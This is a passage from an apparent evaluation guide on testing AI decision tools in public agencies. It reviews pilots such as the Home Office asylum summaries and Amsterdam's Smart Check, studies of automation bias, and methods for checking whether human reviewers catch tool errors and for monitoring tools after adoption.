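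Eight adjudicators took part. The researchers drew 200 past claims in which the worker had quit, excluding any that one of the eight had originally handled. They assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator worked through ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool, and the researchers randomised which came first. Because adjudicators differ a lot, comparing each person's work with and without the tool was a better use of eight people than splitting them into two groups of four. The trial produced 788 of the planned 800 drafts because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

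Six people from the department's quality team and senior management then judged which of two sets of questions for the same claim would be better to send, without knowing who or what had written either. They made 1,598 comparisons, which covered drafts from the trial, the questions the department had sent at the time, and some that the model had written with no human editing.

All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. The software recorded how long each draft took, and the tool saved an average of only four seconds. If the tool made no difference to speed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 80% of the time (p = 0.8).

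The tool made the questionnaires slightly longer, at 4.3 questions on average instead of 3.8. Adjudicators sent a questionnaire for 87% of claims, with or without the tool. When judging quality, the reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool.

| What the reviewers compared | Comparisons | Which they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool against adjudicators without it | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
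| The model alone against the questions originally sent | 90 | The model in 54%, the original in 31%, neither in 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicators without the tool against the questions originally sent | 105 | The adjudicators in 56%, the original in 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Adjudicators with the tool against the model alone | 202 | Adjudicators with the tool, strongly (p < 0.001) |

The middle two rows are the most instructive. If the researchers had compared the model only with past work, they would have seen an apparent improvement and eight satisfied users. Many agencies would buy a tool on weaker evidence. But adjudicators working without the tool beat the past work by a wider margin, so a before-and-after comparison would have credited the tool with an improvement that staff made without it. Magesh and colleagues also describe the model's lead over past work as significant, but its p-value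 of 0.1 misses the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the adjudicators did so much better than the historical record. The eight may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator, since they joined through a mix of interest, availability and selection by managers. Working conditions may also have been better in the trial than in the real job, with no backlog pressure and all the information on one screen. Or the adjudicators may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. The trial can't separate these explanations, and all three could be true.

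The lack of a time saving is easier to understand. The tool helped adjudicators confirm quickly that there was little to ask on simple claims. It also wrote drafts for complicated claims in moments, but adjudicators then spent the time this saved cutting them down to the questions that mattered.

Magesh and colleagues argue that the tool would probably still help during a surge in claims, when agencies hire inexperienced staff in a hurry. They reason that the model alone performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. Their results don't quite support that comparison, because the reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's. The prediction about surges is plausible, but someone would have to test it on new staff under pressure.

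They also report a possible gain in consistency, which matters because a claimant's chances shouldn't depend on who handles the file. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts. Their unassisted drafts were clearly weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool.

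This result is encouraging, but it concerns only two people, so the 96 comparisons make the evidence look broader than it is. The researchers also grouped the adjudicators by their answers to a survey taken after using the tool, not by experience, so the result doesn't establish that the tool helps less experienced staff. Another trial is needed, with the groups chosen beforehand.

The trial also had only eight adjudicators, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Because the claims were old, nobody answered the new questions. The researchers therefore couldn't learn whether better questions led to better decisions, fewer rounds of letters or fewer appeals, and they suggest measuring all three in future.

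### The Home Office asylum pilots

The Home Office tested two tools in 2024, both with comparison groups. One summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries and summarises the relevant parts.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| **When** | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
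| **Staff with the tool** | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| **Staff without it** | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| **Cases logged with the tool** | 334 | 270 |
| **Cases logged without it** | 95 | 214 |
| **Reported saving per case** | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was 32%, so officials without summaries must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing each transcript. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while writing the decision. The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions from each group with its usual quality assurance system. Reviewers upheld similar proportions in both groups, and it concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse.

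That finding is weaker evidence about the summary tool than it seems, mainly because officials never saw the 9% of summaries that specialists had rejected. Those cases went through the normal process. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a specialist who read every summary first. If an agency introduces the tool without that specialist, about 90 in every 1,000 cases will have a faulty summary, and the pilot provides no evidence of how officials would handle them.

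The removal also makes the groups harder to compare. Long or confused interviews are probably harder to summarise, so the specialists probably took some of the hardest cases out of the group with the tool, while equivalent cases stayed in the other group. This could make the tool look faster and safer than it is. The 23 minutes also leaves out the specialists' time.

The published evaluation also doesn't give the number of decisions that reviewers checked. Even if they had checked all 334 and all 95, and upheld about 80% in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 percentage points. With 50 decisions from each group, it would be about 16 points. The results could therefore look "similar" despite a fairly serious decline.

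Leaving the faulty summaries in wouldn't have solved this. If one faulty summary in five led to an unsound decision that the official would otherwise have got right, there would be 18 extra unsound decisions in every 1,000, or 1.8 percentage points. The department would need to check roughly 3,800 decisions in each group just to reduce the margin of error to that size. A cheaper and more informative test would be to give officials past cases with summaries known to be faulty and count how many mistakes they catch.

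The Home Office acknowledges some of the other problems. It chose the units for their availability, and every part of the evaluation relied on self-reporting, including officials' logs of their own cases. In the first phase of the summary pilot, 26 of the 60 officials with the tool answered the survey. In the second, only six of 45 did, and the department left those answers out. Of the first group, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Some officials told interviewers that it saved them little time because it didn't show where in the transcript each point came from.

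An official's log also doesn't show how the 23 minutes were saved. Officials might reread a transcript faster because the summary has reminded them what is in it, which is what the Home Office wants, or they might skip parts of the transcript.

The department recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards. The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. An MP had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister, Alex Norris, replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that quality checks assess whether they considered every document, and that the department was setting up evaluation and feedback for the tool. Norris did not mention specialists checking each summary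 first. Experts were still testing the search tool. A week earlier, an answer to a question about error rates gave the 2024 pilot's figures, according to Parallel Parliament.

### Time that people report and time that somebody measures

The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Office software, give good reason to be wary of self-reported savings. The Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial over a similar period. It asked staff about their experience and also timed a small number of them on set tasks with and without Copilot.

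The timed results were mixed. Staff with Copilot summarised reports faster and better, but saved very little time on emails. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although users had reported saving time on data analysis. The department found no evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. The timed test was too small to settle how much time Copilot saves, but it shows that people can believe a tool is saving them time on a task when the task is taking them longer.

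A tool can save staff time without increasing their output. In one example in *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, civil servants with a language model spend 3 hours 15 minutes on each ministerial briefing, and those without it spend 4 hours 55 minutes. Both groups write about five briefings over the trial. The first group apparently saves more than eight hours per person, but there is no record in the example of how they use that time. An agency that expects a tool to shorten its queue should measure the queue's length directly.

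### How Amsterdam built and dropped Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than the Home Office in looking for harm, and it stopped its project when it found some. The city's caseworkers review each welfare application and pass the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to replace caseworkers in choosing which applications to investigate, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of the faulty applications, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

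The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. People could inspect how it produced each risk score, and the city would investigate anyone who scored above 0.56.

Before the model affected anyone, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was close to silent running, and it succeeded in exposing a serious problem. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

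The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

To correct the model, the city gave more weight in training to Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to all other past cases. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications worth investigating.

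The city had chosen to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, but this correction widened the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports also found that the correction left full-time parents worse off. The model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other people, but the city had not checked parents as a group.

In 2023, Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time followed by real investigations. The city tested whether the model treated applicants without bias and whether it did better than caseworkers. The model failed both tests. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women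 than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

The model probably flagged too many people because cases that deserved investigation were overrepresented in its training data. They made up more than half of that data, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

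Some of the reversal could be chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the women's rate would be 22% higher. But that gap of 2.2 percentage points would be smaller than its margin of error, about 3 points. If the rates of wrong flags were higher, the same 22% difference would be harder to attribute to chance. Either way, the city couldn't say with confidence that the model was fair.

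The pilot's design made the second test harder to judge. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's register entry, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, describes an investigator checking each application after the model had labelled it, which fits the Lighthouse Reports account better. If that account is right, Amsterdam had no control group, and the finding that the model was "no better than caseworkers" comes from a comparison with earlier years.

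The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The Municipality of Amsterdam now lists Smart Check as out of use in the register, but still states in the entry that the model chooses cases for investigation better than staff do.

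Stopping was probably right, since the model had failed by the city's own standards, but it didn't make the process fair. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called it "a bit like no decision". A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the project from the start because they thought scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The pilot's results could not have resolved that objection.

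### Deciding in advance what would stop a rollout

Unlike most agencies, Amsterdam knew what it would test before its pilot began. An agency also needs to set a numerical target for each test beforehand, as it does for accuracy.

Suppose that staff in a benefits agency decide 12% of claims wrongly. The agency works out that a tool would be worth its cost only if it lowered that figure by at least 2 percentage points. It randomly assigns 4,000 claims to staff with the tool and 4,000 to staff without it, and reviewers who can't tell which is which work out the right answers. The margin of error on the difference is then about 1.4 points. The agency can write down what it will do in each case:

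| Measured fall in wrong decisions | Plausible range | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2.7 to 5.3 | Expands, because even the low end is worth having |
| 2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | Extends the trial once, to a number of claims it has already set |
| 0.3 points | −1.1 to 1.7 | Stops, because even the high end isn't worth the cost |

The general rule is to expand only if the whole plausible range is above the minimum worthwhile gain, and to stop if the whole range is below it. Checking 8,000 claims is expensive. An agency that can afford to check only 800 should work out the margin of error before it starts, because almost any result may fall in the middle row.

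The agency should set a separate limit on harm and switch the tool off at once if it breaches that limit, however good its average results. The limit might be a maximum number of people who wrongly lose a payment, or a maximum gap between groups in the share of people wrongly flagged. To judge whether the tool helps, the agency should look at the results only on dates fixed beforehand. If it checks every week and declares success at the first good figure, it will eventually get one by chance, even if the tool has no benefit.

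The rule should also require the agency to restart the count, or report the two versions separately, if the supplier changes the model during the trial. Any case removed because the tool's output was faulty should count as a failure of the tool. Someone other than the person running the project should apply the rule. If the deadline arrives without enough cases to decide either way, the agency should switch the tool off, because otherwise it could keep a bad tool by running a poor trial.

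## Checking whether human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes

When someone doubts a tool's accuracy, agencies often reply that a person makes the final decision, as the British minister did when asked about faulty asylum summaries. They are assuming that officials will notice when the tool is wrong, and they can test this assumption just as they test the tool.

Suppose staff at the hypothetical benefits agency review all 13,500 flagged claims before the agency contacts anyone, and they confirm 95% of the correct flags and 40% of the wrong ones.

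| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags the claim** | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| **Reviewer confirms the flag** | 3,800 | 3,800 | 7,600 |
| **Reviewer rejects the flag** | 200 | 5,700 | 5,900 |

Half of the confirmed flags are wrong, but the review still spares 5,700 claimants a mistaken enquiry and raises precision from 30% to 50%. Because most of the tool's flags are wrong, reviewers would have to reject about 96% of the wrong ones, instead of 60%, for nine in ten confirmed flags to be right.

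The reviewers also can't catch the 1,000 errors that the tool missed, because they never see those claims. Reviewing only the flagged claims therefore can't raise the share of errors the agency finds, and here it lowers that share from 80% to 76%.

### The caseworker experiment

The 95% and 40% are invented, but Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues measured something similar in *LLMs in social services* (2026). They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for SNAP food assistance. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. The questions were based on mistakes recorded in SNAP's quality reviews, and at least two experts in those reviews had verified the correct answer to each.

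The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to a control group that saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance, choosing the most helpful correct one for each question and the most plausible wrong one, if there were any. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions) to 100%.

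| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| Low (53–73%) | 26 | 57% |
| Medium (80–93%) | 17 | 73% |
| High (96–100%) | 51 | 76% |

Even poor advice helped on average, because the caseworkers found the questions so hard. But their accuracy levelled off as the chatbot improved. Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, though they would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion.

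For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so Gosciak and colleagues could compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions on the same questions. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard by how well the control group did on it.

| Questions | Accuracy with no advice | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
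| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong advice from the chatbot lowered accuracy most on easy questions. Without advice, three-quarters of the answers to these questions were right, but with wrong advice, fewer than a third were. The size of this drop is uncertain because there were only four easy questions, but wrong advice lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

On hard questions, the bigger problem was that caseworkers didn't use good advice. The control group scored 22% on these questions, about what people would get by guessing, since each question had four or five options. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%, which means they didn't use its correct answer about a third of the time.

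The same caseworkers trusted the chatbot both too much and too little because they couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their perception of its accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. People who follow a fixed share of a tool's advice, whatever its quality, will rely too much on a bad tool and too little on a good one.

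An agency wants calibrated reliance, which means that staff follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Telling them to be more sceptical won't achieve that by itself, because they would probably reject more of the right suggestions as well as more of the wrong ones.

The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, although in an office they could open the policy manual. These caseworkers also cover many programmes and don't decide SNAP claims, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. More than a third failed an attention check, although the results were similar when they were excluded. The experiment therefore shows how well people can spot a wrong answer just by reading it, and officials who have the time and means to check should do better.

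In other ways it favored the chatbot, since nobody had to work out how to phrase a question. Nava, which developed a chatbot for such caseworkers, also piloted the real product for 14 weeks. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of the caseworkers with access used it. Those users submitted an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time.

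Nava's report also says that the chatbot improves accuracy "by an average of 40%". This must be a relative figure, since average accuracy in the experiment rose by 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%. The average also depends on how many caseworkers the researchers assigned to each level of chatbot accuracy, and more than half of the caseworkers who received advice got it from a nearly perfect chatbot. Nava's own chatbot would have scored between 76% and 82% on the same tests, which is between the low-accuracy and medium-accuracy chatbots, where caseworkers gained 8 and 24 points respectively.

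### When people do adjust to a tool's accuracy

People can learn how far to rely on a tool if they see what happens when they follow it. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had more than 400 people play an online game about drilling for oil. Players chose 25 spots on each of three maps and saw each spot's yield as soon as they clicked. Some had a tool that suggested where to drill, and the researchers varied its accuracy.

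Players followed the more accurate tools more closely, but their ratings of the tools afterwards varied less with accuracy than their behaviour had. An agency that surveys its staff's confidence could therefore miss a difference that shows up in their decisions. It could also mistake satisfaction for benefit, as Colorado might have done with its adjudicators.

The game had low stakes and differed from casework in many other ways, so immediate feedback may not fully explain the contrast with the caseworkers, though it is a plausible explanation. Few officials get such feedback. An official who wrongly confirms a fraud flag may not learn of the mistake until a year later, after an appeal, and may never learn of it.

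### Experiments on public officials

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. Experiments on public decisions have had mixed results.

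Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran "a first experimental test" of automation bias in this setting, according to Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). In the first of three Dutch studies, 605 people saw a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias.

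In their second study, with 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. They call this selective adherence. It means reviewers are less likely to catch errors that fit their prejudices.

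The third study repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. This is encouraging, but the study came shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, their alertness might fade.

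Their test of automation bias is also narrower than the one an agency needs. It compares trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so it would show no bias if people followed wrong advice from both equally often, even though the agency would still make wrong decisions.

Selten and colleagues tested whether police officers trust advice that goes against their own judgement. They gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and asked where they would go to help cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI system recommended one of two places. Earlier interviews with officers had shown which place most would choose. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, they would expect the robbers to head for the motorway. The researchers randomised whether the system recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason.

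| Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matches officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Across 294 responses, officers trusted advice more when it matched professional judgement (p = 0.003). Explanations made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.33). Officers who trusted a recommendation more were somewhat more likely to follow it.

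Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted AI recommendations more when the advice confirmed what they already thought. The gap was only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and officers still rated advice they disagreed with above the midpoint on average, so the paper's conclusion that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought" is too strong. The scenarios also had no verified right answer, so the experiment can't show whether officers were catching mistakes or rejecting good advice. But if reviewers are more suspicious of advice they disagree with, they will be better at catching mistakes that surprise them than mistakes they would have made themselves.

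A later comparison, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had better-calibrated views of AI than a similar sample of the general public and were less prone to automation bias. Training may explain some of this difference, but cadets also differ from the public in other ways. The study treats excessive trust and excessive distrust as separate problems because reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the other.

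### Does human oversight make bad tools acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. Green examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green argues that most of the evidence suggests they can't.

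Human reviewers can trust a tool too much or overrule it badly. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they do so more harshly with Black defendants. Explanations of a tool's recommendations don't reliably help, since in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

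Green also concludes from this that oversight rules legitimize tools that agencies shouldn't be using. If a tool is too inaccurate to use alone and reviewers can't correct it, adding reviewers makes the tool look safe without fixing the problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and it must then be good enough to justify those changes.

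Human oversight also shifts blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Although the officers could have investigated properly, they hadn't chosen the software.

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from the child welfare tool in Allegheny County. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a period when a fault made the tool show staff some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles, they had other information about the case to compare with the score. Green acknowledges this result but treats it as an exception.

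Another reply is that officials seldom just defer to tools. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who use algorithmic tools and found that they most often combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common, and deference was rare. This answers the worry that officials rubber-stamp the tool's output, but it doesn't show that they overrule the tool at the right times, which is what Green mainly disputes. Interviews are also a weak way to detect deference, because people may not notice that a tool has influenced them.

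Green's second conclusion has weaker evidence than the first. A survey of policies can show what legislators assumed, but not how many bad tools agencies would have rejected without a rule on human oversight. The Loomis and Detroit cases show that the problem can happen, but not how common it is. A tool can also be worth having even if reviewers are bad at catching its mistakes. In the caseworker experiment, people using even a weak chatbot did better than people without one.

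Green would still involve people in decisions, but an agency would first have to show that the tool suits the decision and that reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. It would then need public approval before using the tool. Researchers would test the tool first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring those officials after it adopted the tool.

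Requiring public approval for every tool would be slow, and Green would limit the process to high-stakes uses. But the demand for evidence about reviewers is hard to dispute. In 2021, Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and tools together before deployment. The US federal memo now partly addresses this by requiring agencies to assess the staff who operate high-impact AI. An agency could meet that requirement with a quiz, but a test with real cases would be far more informative.

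### Planting errors

The most direct test is to add cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' usual queue and count how many they catch. The agency should also add correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every mistake. In a stronger design, Gosciak and colleagues showed the same question with correct advice to some people and wrong advice to others, so that differences in question difficulty couldn't distort the comparison.

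If the benefits agency plants 100 wrong flags and its reviewers confirm 40, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is good enough to judge the review process. A reviewer who sees ten planted flags and confirms four could plausibly have a true rate of confirming wrong flags anywhere from about 10% to 70%, which is too wide a range to judge that reviewer individually.

Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. If the errors are cruder than the tool's real ones, staff will spot them more easily. Staff who know they are being tested may concentrate harder, and if the agency plants too many errors, staff will start expecting them. It is best to reuse mistakes the tool has actually made and to keep them rare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance, so testing reviewers in a quiet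 week may also overstate their performance.

If the agency plants only surprising errors, it won't find out whether staff accept mistakes that match their expectations. To test this, it can prepare two versions of a file that differ only in the claimant's name or nationality and give them to different reviewers. Gosciak and colleagues varied the age and gender of the imaginary clients and found no significant effect on accuracy, but they didn't vary ethnicity.

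The agency must also ensure that no planted mistake reaches a real claimant. Planting mistakes in copies of closed cases is safest, provided the system stops any letter or payment change before it goes out.

### Counting overrides

Override rates are much easier to obtain, because many systems already record overrides. Workflow systems such as Boston's BOS:311 log approvals, overrides and the timing of decisions, according to *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025).

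A low override rate may mean that staff approve everything, or that the tool is seldom wrong. Under some European and British guidance, decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the tool too often. Green objects that this rewards disagreement even when it doesn't improve the decision. If a tool is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would overrule it in only 1% of cases.

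A high override rate can be just as misleading, because it suggests careful review even when reviewers reject flags at random. The reviewers in the benefits example reject 5,900 of 13,500 flags, an override rate of 44%. If they had rejected the same number at random, the override rate would have been the same, but they would have confirmed about 2,250 right flags and 5,350 wrong ones, leaving precision at 30%.

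To find out which kind of review it has, the agency needs the right answers for a random sample of both overridden and confirmed cases. Checking only the overrides would make the reviewers look excellent, because about 97% of overrides are correct, but it would miss that half of the flags they confirmed were wrong.

Override rates are more useful for showing where to investigate. If one office overrules the tool in 5% of cases and another in 40%, or if staff overrule it more often in favour of one ethnic group, somebody should find out why.

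### Timing the reviewers

The time spent on a case can show that an official didn't properly review it. An official who approves a summary of a 50-page interview in 20 seconds hasn't read the interview. An agency can work out the shortest time needed to read the essential documents, then examine the decisions that took less.

Above that minimum, review time is a weak indicator of quality. In the caseworker experiment, the median time per question averaged 37 seconds with the chatbot and 38 without it, although accuracy was very different. A reviewer who has a file open for ten minutes may be checking the evidence or answering email. Staff who know that the agency is timing them can also wait before clicking "approve".

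The timing target may also conflict with the reason for buying the tool. If an agency expects the tool to save 23 minutes a case, staff will feel pressure to check less. The agency can't claim both the full time saving and the full protection of human review without evidence that the checks still work.

### Asking for a second decision

Blind double review, described earlier as a way to produce reference answers, can also test reviewers. One official reviews a case with the tool, and a second reviews the same case without it. Their disagreements can reveal mistakes that the first official accepted from the tool, including ones that nobody would have thought to plant.

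Officials also disagree when no tool is involved, so the agency needs to measure how often this happens. Suppose officials using the tool disagree with a colleague reviewing blind in 15% of 500 cases, while two officials working without it disagree in 12% of another 500. Only the difference of 3 percentage points could be due to the tool. Even that difference might be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 4 points.

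The two officials can agree and both be wrong, so an expert should also check some of the cases on which they agree. The method is expensive, so an agency will probably have to reserve it for decisions with serious consequences.

A cheaper version uses one official, who records a provisional decision, then sees the tool's output and makes a final decision. The agency can count how often the tool turned a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. Green cites experiments in which people used algorithmic advice better when they had to commit to an answer first. If the agency uses this method only for testing, the results may therefore be better than in everyday work, where staff see the output straight away. If it adopts the method permanently, it will lose some of the time the tool was meant to save.

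### What to do when reviewers miss too much

An obvious remedy is to make the tool's output easier to check, for example by linking each point in an asylum summary to its place in the transcript. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word so that a caseworker can verify the advice, and they are testing whether this improves accuracy. It will help only if staff have time to read the quotation. Gosciak and colleagues are more doubtful about general warnings, which may put people off correct advice as well as mistakes.

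Explaining the tool's reasoning is a less certain remedy, given the police experiment. Two of the experiment's researchers have since helped develop a model of when explanations might help. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) relates this to the task, the individual and the organisation. An agency should test an explanation on its own reviewers before relying on it.

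Training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, according to the research Green reviews. The agency may prevent more wrong confirmations by changing which claims it sends to reviewers. With the strict threshold described earlier, the benefits tool would flag 2,500 claims with errors and 1,900 correct ones. If reviewers still confirmed 95% of the right flags and 40% of the wrong ones, they would confirm 2,375 right flags and 760 wrong ones, so about 76% of confirmed flags would be right instead of 50%. The agency would find 1,425 fewer errors, but 3,040 fewer people with correct claims would face an enquiry. Reviewers would have a third as many flags to check, and the agency could plant errors again to see whether the extra time for each flag helped.

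## Monitoring a tool after it has been adopted

A trial measures a tool's performance over a few weeks or months, but an agency may then use the tool for years. Its performance can drift during that time even if the agency changes nothing.

### Why a good result expires

The cases a tool handles may change after it is adopted. Claims look different in a recession, and people can now use software to help write them. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns that automated tools could bring public bodies a surge of online submissions, more of them poor in quality, and fraud that is harder to detect. If a fraud detector was trained on claims that people wrote themselves, there is no evidence yet of how well it works on claims written by a chatbot.

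Rules change too. A tool that applies an income limit of £20,000 will start getting some claims wrong on the day the limit rises.

Suppliers also replace or extend their models. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff Microsoft's Copilot Chat. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), Copilot Chat could not search the web when inspectors examined it, but the department has since reported that it can. Any test of its answers before that change was therefore a test of a tool without web search. Changes like this are easy to miss because suppliers now build AI into the background of ordinary office software, as the National Audit Office points out.

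Finally, staff change how they use a tool. An official who checks every summary against its transcript in the first month may stop after fifty good ones. Staff who rely on a tool for a long time may also lose the skills they need to check it, a risk that British agencies should assess, according to *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. Some pilots gradually enter routine use without anyone adding the controls that routine use needs.

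US federal agencies have to monitor high-impact AI for such changes, but they design the monitoring themselves.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

The hypothetical benefits agency's tool leaves 86,500 claims unflagged each year, of which 1,000 (about 1.2%) contain an error. Nobody normally looks at these claims again, so the agency needs to draw a random sample of them every month and have experienced staff decide each one from scratch without seeing the tool's output, much as reviewers do for SNAP, the food assistance program.

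Suppose it re-reviews 200 unflagged claims a month. It should expect to find two or three errors, and it sets an alarm at six. If *p* is the share of unflagged claims with an error, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is:

chance of *k* errors = C(200, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

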